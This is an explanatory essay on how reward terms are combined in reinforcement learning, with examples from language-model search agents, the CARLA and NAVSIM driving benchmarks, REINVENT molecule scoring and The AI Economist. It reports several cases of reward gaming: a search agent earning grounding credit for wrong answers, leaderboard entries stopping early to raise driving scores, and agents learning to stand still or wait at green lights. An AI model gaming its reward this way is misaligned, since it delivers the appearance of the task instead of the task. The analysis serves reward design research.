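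For comparison, Li and colleagues tried the additive rule used for Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the rule as adding a length reward with an explicit weight. When Li and colleagues used it, training collapsed, and they attribute this to adding the length reward without making it depend on success. The developers of Kimi k1.5 evidently got a similar rule to work, so the collapse may also depend on the rest of the training setup.

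### A closer match between sum and product

The sum didn't collapse in *Self-Harmony*, the matched comparison mentioned earlier. The method trains a model on questions without known answers. The model makes several attempts at a question, rewords it and makes several attempts at the new version. The training target is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its frequencies in the two sets. An answer that appears 50% of the time in one set and 10% in the other scores 0.17, while one that appears 30% of the time in both scores 0.3. Adding the frequencies would give both answers 0.6.

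Multiplication comes in when the model rewrites and answers the question in one go. The reward is

(1 − w_f·F) × (1 − w_d·D) × C

where C is 1 if the answer matches the target and 0 otherwise, F is a penalty for bad format, D is a penalty for too little diversity, and w_f and w_d are weights. For small penalties and a correct answer, this is approximately C − w_f·F − w_d·D, which the researchers used as the matched sum. On a set of medium-difficulty maths problems, both rules ended at similar accuracy. The product improved slightly faster early on.

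The researchers attribute the difference to the product's strict AND, but the two rules gave such similar rewards that the test was unlikely to produce a large difference. With both penalty weights at 0.1, the usual setting, a correct answer with the maximum penalties gets 0.81 from the product and 0.80 from the sum. A wrong answer gets 0 from the product and between −0.2 and 0 from the sum. The reward for answering the original question was the same under both rules.

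This result is compatible with the collapse that Li and colleagues saw. The extra rewards in *Self-Harmony* hardly compete with accuracy, because a model can write a neat, varied question and still answer it correctly. A reward for brevity does compete with accuracy, because reasoning takes space. The choice of aggregation rule probably matters most when a model can earn the secondary reward more easily by forgoing the main one.

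### A search agent that earned credit for wrong answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes such a case in detail. He trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The original reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

R = F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions

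F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. The other three terms penalise too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. The model could earn the grounding reward whether or not its answer was correct.

At step 500, the model answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000 that had fallen to 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure was about 88%. Around step 1,302, the answers became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the maximum length, in case truncated answers were the cause, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

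He replaced the sum with

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·A

where A is the weighted total of the other four terms. The factor F1·σ(F1) acts as a gate, which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma preferred a gradual gate to an on-off switch so that a nearly correct answer would still earn something for good grounding.

The new reward is a product, since it equals F1 × (1 + σ(F1)·A). A completely wrong answer gets zero reward regardless of penalties, so the cost term no longer discourages a model from searching dozens of times before giving a wrong answer. If A falls below about −1.1, making a nearly perfect answer more correct lowers the reward, which is the sign problem that affects products generally.

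Verma reports that the gate stopped the model from exploiting the reward. He then removed parts of the system one at a time:

- With F1 as the only reward, the model searched excessively and training collapsed at around step 600.
- With all five terms but no gate, training survived, but the results were worse and declined.
- With a gate of constant strength, the results were the worst of all the changes to the reward's structure.
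- The tests of individual terms were incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, the one without the cost penalty stopped at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty hadn't started.

The second result is the fairest test of the gate, and it shows a smaller effect than the collapse suggests. Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of training but isn't needed to prevent collapse. The first result favours using several reward terms. He suggests that the other terms still give the model something to learn from when F1 stops distinguishing between answers.

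His final numbers are uncertain. Two evaluations of the same trained model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't found out why they differ. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that he attributes to the sum, though those two scores were presumably measured the same way. Changes unrelated to the reward also had large effects. For example, letting the agent take four turns per question raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that need several searches.

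Verma also warns against using a gate too early. If F1 is near zero on almost every attempt, the gate stays shut and the model can't learn the behaviours that would help it find answers. He recommends first training on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

### Power means over objectives and people

Other researchers vary the combination rule instead of choosing between a sum and a product. *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains language models on weighted power means of several rewards, where p = 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. It assumes that each reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model don't meet that condition until someone chooses a zero point.

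The practical difficulty is that a new p or a new set of weights normally means training the model again. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, explain how the method avoids this by breaking the problem into a series of weighted sums. Weighted sums are easy to handle because of the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. If one model is the best for each reward separately, then the best model for a weighted sum, with weights that add to 1, gives each answer a probability proportional to

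(probability under model 1)^w1 × (probability under model 2)^w2 × …

The weighted sum of rewards becomes a Cobb–Douglas product of model probabilities, so a developer can train one model per objective and combine them with almost no further training.

Someone still has to pick p. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) proposes a small portfolio of policies, chosen so that for any p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy is close to the best. A decision-maker can then compare what the policies do instead of debating the value of p. Shapira and colleagues also describe ways to learn the weights from data, for example by modelling which objective people choose to give feedback on. That would remove some of the guesswork in setting exponents, although people may not comment most on the objectives they care about most.

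Power means have a different purpose when the terms belong to groups of people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to split a limited preference-collection budget among groups of users. It proves that maximising average satisfaction can leave one group far below its requirement, even when the budget could meet every group's requirement. Suitable weights in a power mean can prevent this.

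The weights have less influence as p falls. Suppose one policy gives two groups satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.5, while another gives both 0.6. Under the geometric mean, the first policy is better if the first group's exponent is above about 0.39. With p low enough, the second policy is better for any positive weights, because only the worst-off group counts. A developer who wants to give some groups more influence than others therefore can't use a very negative p.

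## Product scores in driving, molecule design and simulated tax policy

Most of the product scores described so far come from experiments by a single research group, but a few are used more widely. A public driving competition ranks its entries by one, a molecule generator developed at the drug company AstraZeneca offers another, and a simulated government has used a third to set taxes. The driving score is the most instructive because competitors had a strong reason to look for its weaknesses and found a serious one.

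### CARLA's driving score

CARLA is a simulator for testing self-driving software, with a public leaderboard. Each entry drives a simulated car along a set of routes. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the score for one route as

driving score = R × p1^n1 × p2^n2 × …

where R is the percentage of the route completed, n1, n2 and so on count the infractions of each type, and each p is the penalty factor for that type. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. The leaderboard multiplies within each route and then averages over routes, so the score is an expected scalarised return (ESR).

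Each infraction removes a fixed share of the remaining score, which creates trade-offs that few people would choose. For example, running two red lights leaves 0.49 of the score, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian.

Suppose a car commits λ infractions per km, each of which multiplies the score by p. If it drives d km of a route of length L and then stops, it scores

(d/L) × p^(λd)

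The logarithm of this is log d − λ·d·log(1/p), plus a constant. Its slope, 1/d − λ·log(1/p), reaches zero at

d = 1/(λ·log(1/p))

with natural logarithms. For a car that hits another vehicle every 2 km, p is 0.6, λ is 0.5 and the best stopping point is 3.9 km. On a 10 km route, stopping there scores about 0.14 out of 1, while finishing scores 0.08.

This calculation assumes that collisions come at regular intervals. If they come at random with the same average rate, the best stopping point moves to 1/(λ·(1 − p)), or 5 km. Stopping there scores 0.18 on average and finishing scores 0.14, so the car still has an incentive to stop early, but a weaker one. The number of collisions so far doesn't affect where the car should stop, because earlier collisions reduce the score for stopping and the score for driving on by the same factor.

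Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) documented the problem in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* while competing on the leaderboard. They used I for the share of its score that a car keeps per km. On an average route of about 10.3 km, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907, which corresponds to about two vehicle collisions per route. They estimated I at 0.43 for their own car, TransFuser++, which put its best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because the estimates were rough, they stopped it after 1.5 km.

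They also measured the effect on a public set of long routes. PDM-Lite, in the last row, is a program with hand-written rules that reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator.

| Car | Route completed | Average penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, driving on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TransFuser++, stopping early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| PDM-Lite, driving on | 92.4% | 0.44 | 40.20 |

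The car that stopped early covered a sixth of the distance but scored five times as much. In the first row, the driving score is well below the product of averages, 68.5 × 0.04 = 2.7, because the car tended to incur its worst penalties on the routes where it drove furthest. This covariance makes ESR differ from a product of averages.

The incentive to stop early mainly affects weak drivers on long routes. PDM-Lite lost only about 7% of its score per km, just little enough that finishing the route was still its best plan. On the 150 m routes of another CARLA benchmark, a car would have to lose over 99% of its score per km before stopping early gave it a higher score.

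Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that all the good entries stopped early, deliberately or not, because none completed more than 18.1% of the official test routes. The inference is doubtful because poor driving systems also get stuck. UniAD, an older system they tested without early stopping, completed only 1.4% of the public routes.

### Two repairs

In March 2025, CARLA changed the rule. Its announcement explained that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps the multiplication by route completion but replaces the penalty with

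P = 1/(1 + c1·n1 + c2·n2 + …)

where the coefficient c is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. A single infraction costs about the same as before, but repeated ones cost much less:

| What happens on a 10 km route | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes with one vehicle collision | 60 | 59 |
| Finishes with five vehicle collisions | 8 | 22 |
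| Stops after 4 km with two vehicle collisions | 14 | 17 |

If infractions come at a steady rate, the new score always rises with distance, so finishing is best. When infractions are random, stopping early can still give a higher expected score, although CARLA concludes that the strategy no longer works. Suppose a car that averages one vehicle collision every 2 km reaches the halfway point without any. If it stops, it scores 50. If it drives on, it can expect two or three collisions and an average score of about 44. The first collision lowers the new score far more than the fifth, so a car with no collisions has the most to lose by driving on.

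Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different fix, which multiplies route completion by I, the penalty per km. Driving further at the same standard leaves I unchanged, so the score rises in proportion to distance. With the old penalty factors, the lucky car would score 50 by stopping and about 88 on average by finishing. This rule is lenient, however, because one pedestrian collision in 10 km would leave 93% of the score. In their own test, Zimmerlin and colleagues cut every factor to a fifth of its old value, so the factor for a pedestrian collision fell from 0.5 to 0.1.

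### NAVSIM's gates

NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans against recordings of real traffic. The other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. *NAVSIM* (2024) sorts its checks by importance. The most serious ones multiply the score, and the rest go into a weighted average. With the weights that *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists, the score is

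NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap from a possible collision, EP measures progress, and C measures comfort. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) adds that NC is 0.5 instead of 0 when the car hits a static object.

The two multiplied checks work as switches, so all gradual trade-offs happen inside the average, where the terms have fixed weights. A plan that makes no progress but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58, while CARLA's driving score would be 0. Giving that plan partial credit is easier to defend over four seconds, when a car may have a good reason to stand still, than over a whole route. The second version of NAVSIM adds two more switches and more terms to the average, which raises the plan's score to 11/16, or 0.69.

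### Training on a product of progress and penalties

A leaderboard score can also suggest a reward for training. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a simulated car with the reward

r = progress × p1 × p2 × … − T

at each time step. Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. Each p is 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule, such as the speed limit, when it falls below 1. A serious infraction such as a collision ends the episode. T is 1 for a collision or a red light and 0 otherwise.

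Multiplying at each step removes the incentive to stop early. In CARLA's driving score, a collision reduces the credit for the distance already driven. With the per-step reward, the car keeps what it has earned but loses any later earnings and one point, which is what it gets for completing 1% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues point out that finishing without an infraction is best under both rules. However, the rules rank imperfect drivers differently, and all cars drive imperfectly during training.

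The per-step product can't penalize a stationary car, because the car makes no progress for a penalty factor to reduce. The designers can keep a penalty active for several steps so that it takes effect when the car moves again. They also have to keep the factor above zero for infractions that an untrained car can't avoid, such as those involving comfort, or the car would earn nothing. In a second simulator, nuPlan, every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, so the designers added a constant bonus for each step to give the car a reason to avoid crashing after it finishes.

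Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with the one from Roach, an earlier driving program. Roach's reward sums terms for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation, all set by hand-written rules. The batch size in the table is the number of time steps that the learning algorithm, PPO, uses for each update. The scores are CARLA driving scores, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

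| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batch, the cars trained on the summed reward mostly learned not to drive, which kept their position and orientation scores high. Some learned, at least for a while, to wait at green lights. A car standing still at a red light received the full speed reward, and the lights were red most of the time, so it could get more reward by waiting for the next red. A product with progress as a factor gives no reward for either behaviour.

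At the smaller batch size, however, the summed reward was better by 13 points. With each reward at its better batch size, the product reward leads by 38 to 34, a small gap for five runs with this much variation. Its more important advantage is that it kept working as training was scaled up. With 300 million time steps and a batch size of 16,384, the car scored 64. Jaeger and colleagues report a 42-point lead over Roach, but they compare their largest run with a version of Roach trained with its original settings on a thirtieth of the data.

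The new reward also drops the hand-written targets and limits the total a car can earn, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of multiplication. A reward that subtracted the soft penalties from progress, with everything else unchanged, would have shown how much the multiplication contributed.

### Scoring molecules

Drug designers want a molecule that binds to its target, dissolves in water, isn't toxic and is possible to make. REINVENT is an open-source program that proposes molecules as strings of text and learns from a score for each one. Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, give its two ways of combining K component scores:

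weighted product: S = (φ1^w1 × φ2^w2 × … × φK^wK)^(1/(w1 + w2 + … + wK))

weighted sum: S = (w1·φ1 + w2·φ2 + … + wK·φK)/(w1 + w2 + … + wK)

The weights become exponents in the product, and the outer root makes the exponents add to 1. Each φ is a desirability function, which converts a measured property into a score from 0 to 1. One common function stays close to 1 inside a preferred range and falls off smoothly on both sides. For molecular weight, the range might be 200 to 500 daltons.

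*Reinvent 4* (Loeffler, He and colleagues, 2024) describes filters for unwanted chemical structures that multiply the total score by 0 or 1, whichever mean the user selects. With the weighted sum, REINVENT's score therefore has the same structure as NAVSIM's.

The learning rule gives a zero a particular meaning. For each molecule, REINVENT calculates a target

log(target probability) = log(original probability) + σ·S

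and trains the generator to move towards it. The original probability comes from a model trained on known molecules, and σ is 128 in the standard settings. Suppose a molecule has four equally weighted scores, three of them perfect and one zero. The weighted sum gives it 0.75, which adds 96 to the logarithm of its target probability, so the generator learns to produce many more molecules like it. The product gives it 0, and its target stays at the original probability. A failed molecule therefore gets no encouragement, but it gets no punishment either. Loeffler and colleagues note that the generator learns little from bad examples early in training.

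Chemists have mostly chosen between the arithmetic and geometric means by argument rather than by testing both. *GuacaMol* (2018), a set of benchmark tasks for molecule generators, uses both means and notes that only the geometric mean requires a molecule to meet every criterion at least partly. *MolRGen* (2026) gives much the same reason for using the geometric mean to train language models that design molecules.

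*C-MORAL* (2026) argues that summing reward terms inevitably drives the generator to maximise one easy property and sacrifice another. This follows only if the frontier of achievable properties bends inward. *C-MORAL* describes such frontiers as typical for properties like binding strength and drug-likeness, but the shape surely depends on the properties and the target.

*SyntheMol-RL*, a project to design antibiotics, used REINVENT with a weighted product of four scores: predicted antibacterial activity, solubility, ease of synthesis and molecular weight. The researchers gave the last three a weight of 1, tried weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 for activity, and found that 5 produced the most hits.

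All five weights rank molecules identically because the last three scores can only be 0 or 1. A molecule that gets 0 on any of them has a total score of 0 at every weight, and one that gets 1 on all three has a total score of A^(w/(w + 3)), where A is the activity score and w is its weight. We therefore can't conclude from this formula that activity deserves five times the weight of solubility.

Changing w only changes the gaps between scores. For activity scores of 0.5 and 0.9, a weight of 1 gives 0.84 and 0.97, a weight of 5 gives 0.65 and 0.94, and a weight of 100 gives 0.51 and 0.90. These gaps affect REINVENT because it multiplies the score by σ. The best weight probably reflects how strongly the generator needs to favour good molecules over mediocre ones, unless the differences between runs were due to chance. To trade activity against solubility, the researchers would have needed a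 solubility score that could take intermediate values between 0 and 1.

Sundin and colleagues tried to make the choice of desirability functions less arbitrary. Their program shows molecules to a chemist, who marks each one as good or bad. They treat the product score as the probability that the chemist marks a molecule as good, and use the ratings to estimate the upper and lower limits of each property's preferred range. The chemist must still supply the weights. In their tests, the adapted scores led to molecules that better matched the chemist's goal.

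### Equality times productivity

Taxing high earners to pay everyone else increases equality, but it can reduce output by discouraging work. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated a small economy to look for better tax rates. Four or ten worker agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. A separate agent, the planner, sets the tax rates each year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning.

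One of the planner's two objectives is a product:

social welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G·N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

The planner's reward at each step is the change in this product. Without discounting, those changes add up to the product's final value minus its starting value, so the planner maximises a product of totals with an ordinary per-step reward. This works because the planner can see the workers' coins in the simulation, so the state already contains the running totals that an agent maximising an ESR product normally has to track separately.

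Equality and productivity both have an exponent of 1, so a 1% rise in equality always offsets about a 1% fall in productivity. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than in an economy without taxes, which raises the product by 31%. The product would still have been higher with the taxes if productivity had fallen by 30%. A larger exponent on productivity would suit readers who find that trade-off unacceptable.

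The product also has a simpler form. The Gini index divides the differences between workers by their total coins, and multiplying by productivity cancels that total. If C1 to C4 are the holdings of four workers from poorest to richest, then

equality × productivity = 2·C1 + 1.33·C2 + 0.67·C3 + 0·C4

This is a weighted sum whose weights depend on rank, like the functions that Siddique and colleagues studied. An extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the product if that worker keeps it, but adds 1 if the planner taxes it and shares it out equally. With two workers, the product is twice the poorer one's holdings, so maximising it means maximising the minimum.

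Equality and productivity are summary measures of the whole group, so multiplying them doesn't protect each member the way Nash welfare, the product of individual holdings, does. If one of four workers has nothing and the others have 10 coins each, Nash welfare is 0, but equality times productivity is 20 out of a possible 30.

In the main layout of the simulated world, the planner's taxes raised the product by over 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten, compared with taxes from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed for a weighted average of people's utilities in a one-step economy. Zheng and colleagues partly compensated by tuning the formula to give the best result on each objective.

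The other objective was a sum of the workers' utilities, with more weight on the poor. Saez's taxes always beat a version of the US federal schedule on that sum, but the federal schedule often did better on the product, especially with ten workers.

The two objectives measure different things, so comparing them doesn't test multiplying against adding. Labour lowers a worker's utility, but the product is computed only from coins. If everyone worked twice as hard for one more coin each, the product would rise even if their utility fell.

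## Minimum rules, thresholds and constraints compared with the product

Multiplying reward terms discourages an agent from sacrificing one objective for another, but doesn't forbid it. Stricter rules score only the worst term, rank the objectives by importance, set limits, or require the agent to pass a list of tests. Three outcomes for the walking robot, written as (speed, energy saved), show how these rules differ. They are (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.25). The equally weighted sum scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.63, in that order, and the geometric mean scores them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5.

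### Scoring only the worst term

The minimum rule is R = min(r1, r2, …, rK). It gives the three outcomes scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, so (0.5, 0.5) ranks first. But it gives (0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.5) the same score, although the second is plainly better. A variant called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest terms.

Like the sum, the minimum can rank outcomes differently when one term is rescaled. Under the minimum, (0.5, 0.5) ranks above (1.0, 0.25), where the first number is the speed score. If every speed score is halved, the outcomes become (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), which tie.

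Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the minimum to expected returns, so the agent maximises the lowest one. They prove that this is equivalent to finding the weights, adding to 1, that minimise the highest weighted sum of expected returns any policy can reach.

In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The search gives each objective a weight of 0.5, so the first two actions tie at a weighted reward of 1.5 per step and the third earns 1. These weights alone don't ensure the best minimum, because an agent could always take the first action and earn 0 on the second objective. To maximise the minimum, it has to pick the first two actions equally often, which averages 1.5 on both objectives. Park and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus for randomness that makes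 the agent mix the two actions. Taking the minimum at every step would favour the third action, so the designer has to decide whether to combine the terms at each step or after averaging, as with a product.

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simpler method for tasks with several agents. It estimates each agent's return from a batch of episodes and changes the policy only to raise the lowest return. If the returns are 8 and 2, this method gives them weights of 0 and 1, while the geometric mean of the average returns would give them weights of 0.25 and 1.

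### Thresholds in order of importance

A designer may care about saving energy only until the robot has saved enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a rule for this case. The designer orders the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold τ. The rule first ranks outcomes by min(r1, τ1), so all values above the threshold count as equal, and uses the next objective only to break ties.

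Suppose saving energy takes priority over speed. With an energy threshold of 0.2, (0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.25) tie on energy because both meet the threshold, and (1.0, 0.25) wins on speed. With a threshold of 0.4, only (0.5, 0.5) meets it, so (0.5, 0.5) wins. In both cases (0.9, 0.1) comes last and would do so however high its speed score was.

Some versions use slack instead of a threshold. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, a threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible.

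The rule is hard to learn from. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the usual method, thresholded Q-learning, which caps each objective's estimated return at its threshold. In each state, the agent keeps the actions that are best on the first objective, then picks among them using the second. The Bellman equation doesn't hold for this ordering, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

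Tercan and Prabhu cite earlier work by Vamplew and others in which thresholded Q-learning clearly beat a weighted sum when most good solutions lay in concave parts of the Pareto front. The weighted sum did better when rewards arrived during the episode, because the thresholded agent ignored what it had already earned. An agent maximising a product of episode totals also needs to keep track of past rewards. Tercan and Prabhu found further failures in a common type of task, where the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route taken. Their alternative adjusts the policy directly, improving the most important unmet objective while protecting those ranked above it.

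### The soft-maximin study

A threshold gives the agent no reason to improve the lower objective until it has met the higher one. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a gentler rule between the sum and the minimum. They transform each objective's value x with a curve that is steeper for losses than for gains, then add the results. They tested four transformations:

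- ELA is 1 − exp(−x), which never rises above 1.
- SFELLA is log(x + 1) for positive x and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.
- LELA is x + 1 − exp(−x), which keeps growing at least as fast as x.
- SEBA leaves performance unchanged and turns a safety violation x into −x².

Unlike a product, these rules accept negative values. For positive values, though, SFELLA is the same sum of log(x + 1) that Peng and colleagues used, which is the logarithm of a Cobb–Douglas product with shifted zero points. The scale of the terms determines how strongly each rule favours balance:

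| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| ELA, all values multiplied by 10 | 1.63 | 1.99 | 1.92 |
| SFELLA | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| SFELLA, all values multiplied by 10 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 3.65 |

On the original scale, both rules rank the same outcome best as the sum does. Larger values move ELA towards the minimum and SFELLA towards the ordinary product, which gives the last two outcomes the same score.

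The main tests used four small grid worlds from earlier work on avoiding side effects. In one of them, BreakableBottles, an agent carries bottles along a corridor, earning 25 for each delivery and losing 1 per step. It can carry two bottles at once, but then it may drop and break one. A separate safety objective penalises bottles on the floor. In another world the agent can pick up dropped bottles, in a third it has to push a box without trapping it in a corner, and in the fourth it should close doors behind it.

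The baseline was a thresholded agent that put safety first. It already performed as well as possible after training, so the comparison was of mistakes made during the 5,000 training episodes, with 100 runs per setting. SFELLA did best in the widest range of settings. Its advantage was clearest in BreakableBottles, where the thresholded agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then stopped making progress because every step towards the goal risked a breakage. The thresholded agent did better than SFELLA in the box-pushing world.

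The researchers had expected the thresholded agent to perform badly when they multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, but the results were mixed. When they rescaled the safety reward, SFELLA beat the thresholded agent in 5 of 16 cases and lost in 2. SFELLA got worse in BreakableBottles when they rounded the values to coarse steps, which supports their explanation that it learns faster there because it responds to small changes in both objectives.

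They also tested an agent that had to balance food, drink and gold. When gold was worth 16 times its original value, the agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it under SFELLA, compared with 40 under an older rule equivalent to ELA. Because ELA has an upper limit, an agent with plenty of gold gains almost nothing by collecting more. All the tests used toy worlds with two or three objectives, and none included an ordinary product. The transformation that Maura-Rivero and colleagues later tried on language models has a shape similar to SFELLA's.

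### Constraints with a learned price

Constrained reinforcement learning separates what the agent should maximise from what it must respect. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the agent maximises its expected return J while keeping an expected total cost C at or below a limit d. The usual method turns this into

J − λ·(C − d)

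where the multiplier λ is a price on the cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which tends to rise while the agent exceeds the limit and fall otherwise.

Suppose the robot should be as fast as possible while saving at least 0.4 of its energy. Of the three outcomes, only (0.5, 0.5) meets this limit. When the weight on energy saving is 0, the agent chooses (1.0, 0.25), which saves too little, so the weight is increased. Once it exceeds 2, (0.5, 0.5) becomes the best outcome. With a limit of 0.2, (1.0, 0.25) would be the best permitted outcome.

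For any fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum, and the algorithm searches for the weight. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the ordinary reward to zero and states every objective as a constraint, so the multipliers replace hand-tuned weights. The designer still has to choose the limits, but a limit such as "save at least 40%" is easier to discuss with the robot's owner than a weight of 2.

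The standard formula applies the limit to an average. A robot that achieves (0.5, 0.5) on 60% of its crossings and (1.0, 0.25) on the rest averages (0.7, 0.4). It meets the limit and is faster than a robot that always achieves (0.5, 0.5), but it saves too little energy on 40% of its crossings. That may be acceptable if the only concern is the electricity bill, but not if a low battery leaves the robot stranded.

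Constraints can also disrupt learning when the agent can't yet satisfy them. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) imposed an impossible constraint for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with a feasible one for 2.5 million. The Lagrange multiplier kept growing, errors in the agent's value estimates grew out of control, and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable. A product has the opposite problem, because an untrained agent can be stuck on a plateau where it earns no reward.

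*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the best results with an additional "bootstrap constraint" on succeeding at the task. While the agent is still searching for a policy that meets every constraint, the multiplier on success also strengthens the main reward. This gives the agent detailed guidance towards the goal instead of only a signal that it has failed.

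### Rewarding passed tests

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Yu, Wu and Ke, in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, proposed replacing the reward function with tests of whole episodes. Pass-fail tests define success, such as "the robot stays above a certain height". Indicative tests return a number, such as average height, to guide learning. To compare two episodes, their method goes through these steps:

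1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the episode that passes more tests is better.
3. If the numbers are equal, the method compares results test by test, starting with the test that agents have passed least often.
4. If the episodes are still tied, it compares the indicative results, starting with the measure that the agent has improved least.

One network learns from these comparisons to turn the indicative results into a single score for the episode, and a second network divides that score among the time steps. The agent still maximises a number, but the program learns how to combine the measures.

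If the robot must score at least 0.4 on both objectives, (0.5, 0.5) passes both tests and ranks first. The other two outcomes pass only the speed test, and (1.0, 0.25) ranks above (0.9, 0.1) because it is better on both measures. If the energy test requires only 0.2, (0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.25) tie, and the extra speed of the second outcome doesn't count.

Counting passed tests can rank a worse behavior higher while the agent is still failing some tests. Suppose a car has one test for not hitting anyone and two for comfort. A smooth drive that hits a pedestrian passes two tests and a jerky but safe drive passes one, so the drive with the collision scores higher. Passing all three tests still scores highest, as it should, but a car that can't do so may learn the wrong compromise.

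Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. One task, running on two legs, has a reward that is partly a product:

((3·height + upright)/4) × ((5·speed + 1)/6)

An agent trained on this reward with soft actor-critic stayed upright and ran fast, but didn't keep its body high enough, even though height has three times the weight of uprightness. The formula allows the agent to trade height for speed. At full speed, lowering the height score from 1 to 0.8 reduces the reward by 15%, while halving the speed score at full height reduces it by 42%. Crouching can therefore easily increase the total reward if it helps the robot run.

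The test-driven agent ran equally fast and met the height and posture requirements better, though its movements were less steady. Across the tasks, the method matched or beat training on the built-in rewards, even when the researchers measured performance with those rewards, but it learned more slowly at first. With PPO, it fell well short on some tasks. A larger weight on height might also have corrected the crouch, so the tests help mainly by letting the designer state the required height directly.

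### Does balance protect against Goodhart's law?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A school judged only on exam results may teach pupils to pass exams without understanding the subject. Smith and colleagues argue that an agent is less likely to exploit any single measure if it has several objectives and none can dominate. Pushing one measure to an extreme then gains the agent little, particularly if it harms another.

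*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, describes each objective as a "safety objective" against the others. For example, an AI system that maximised human happiness might confine people in a comfortable "gilded cage", but an objective for human autonomy would count against that. The 2024 review *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests that separate objectives may produce aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward.

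The argument depends on the measures being "somewhat uncorrelated". If two measures share a flaw, the agent can exploit both at once. Suppose a language model's answers get separate scores for clarity and helpfulness, and both scoring models favour long answers. If padding raises each score by 20%, the geometric mean also rises by 20%, so the second score provides no protection.

Smith and colleagues did not test the argument. A narrow version of it has some support from the search agent described earlier, which earned credit for well-supported wrong answers until its developer made that credit depend on correctness. But a product leaves several gaps.

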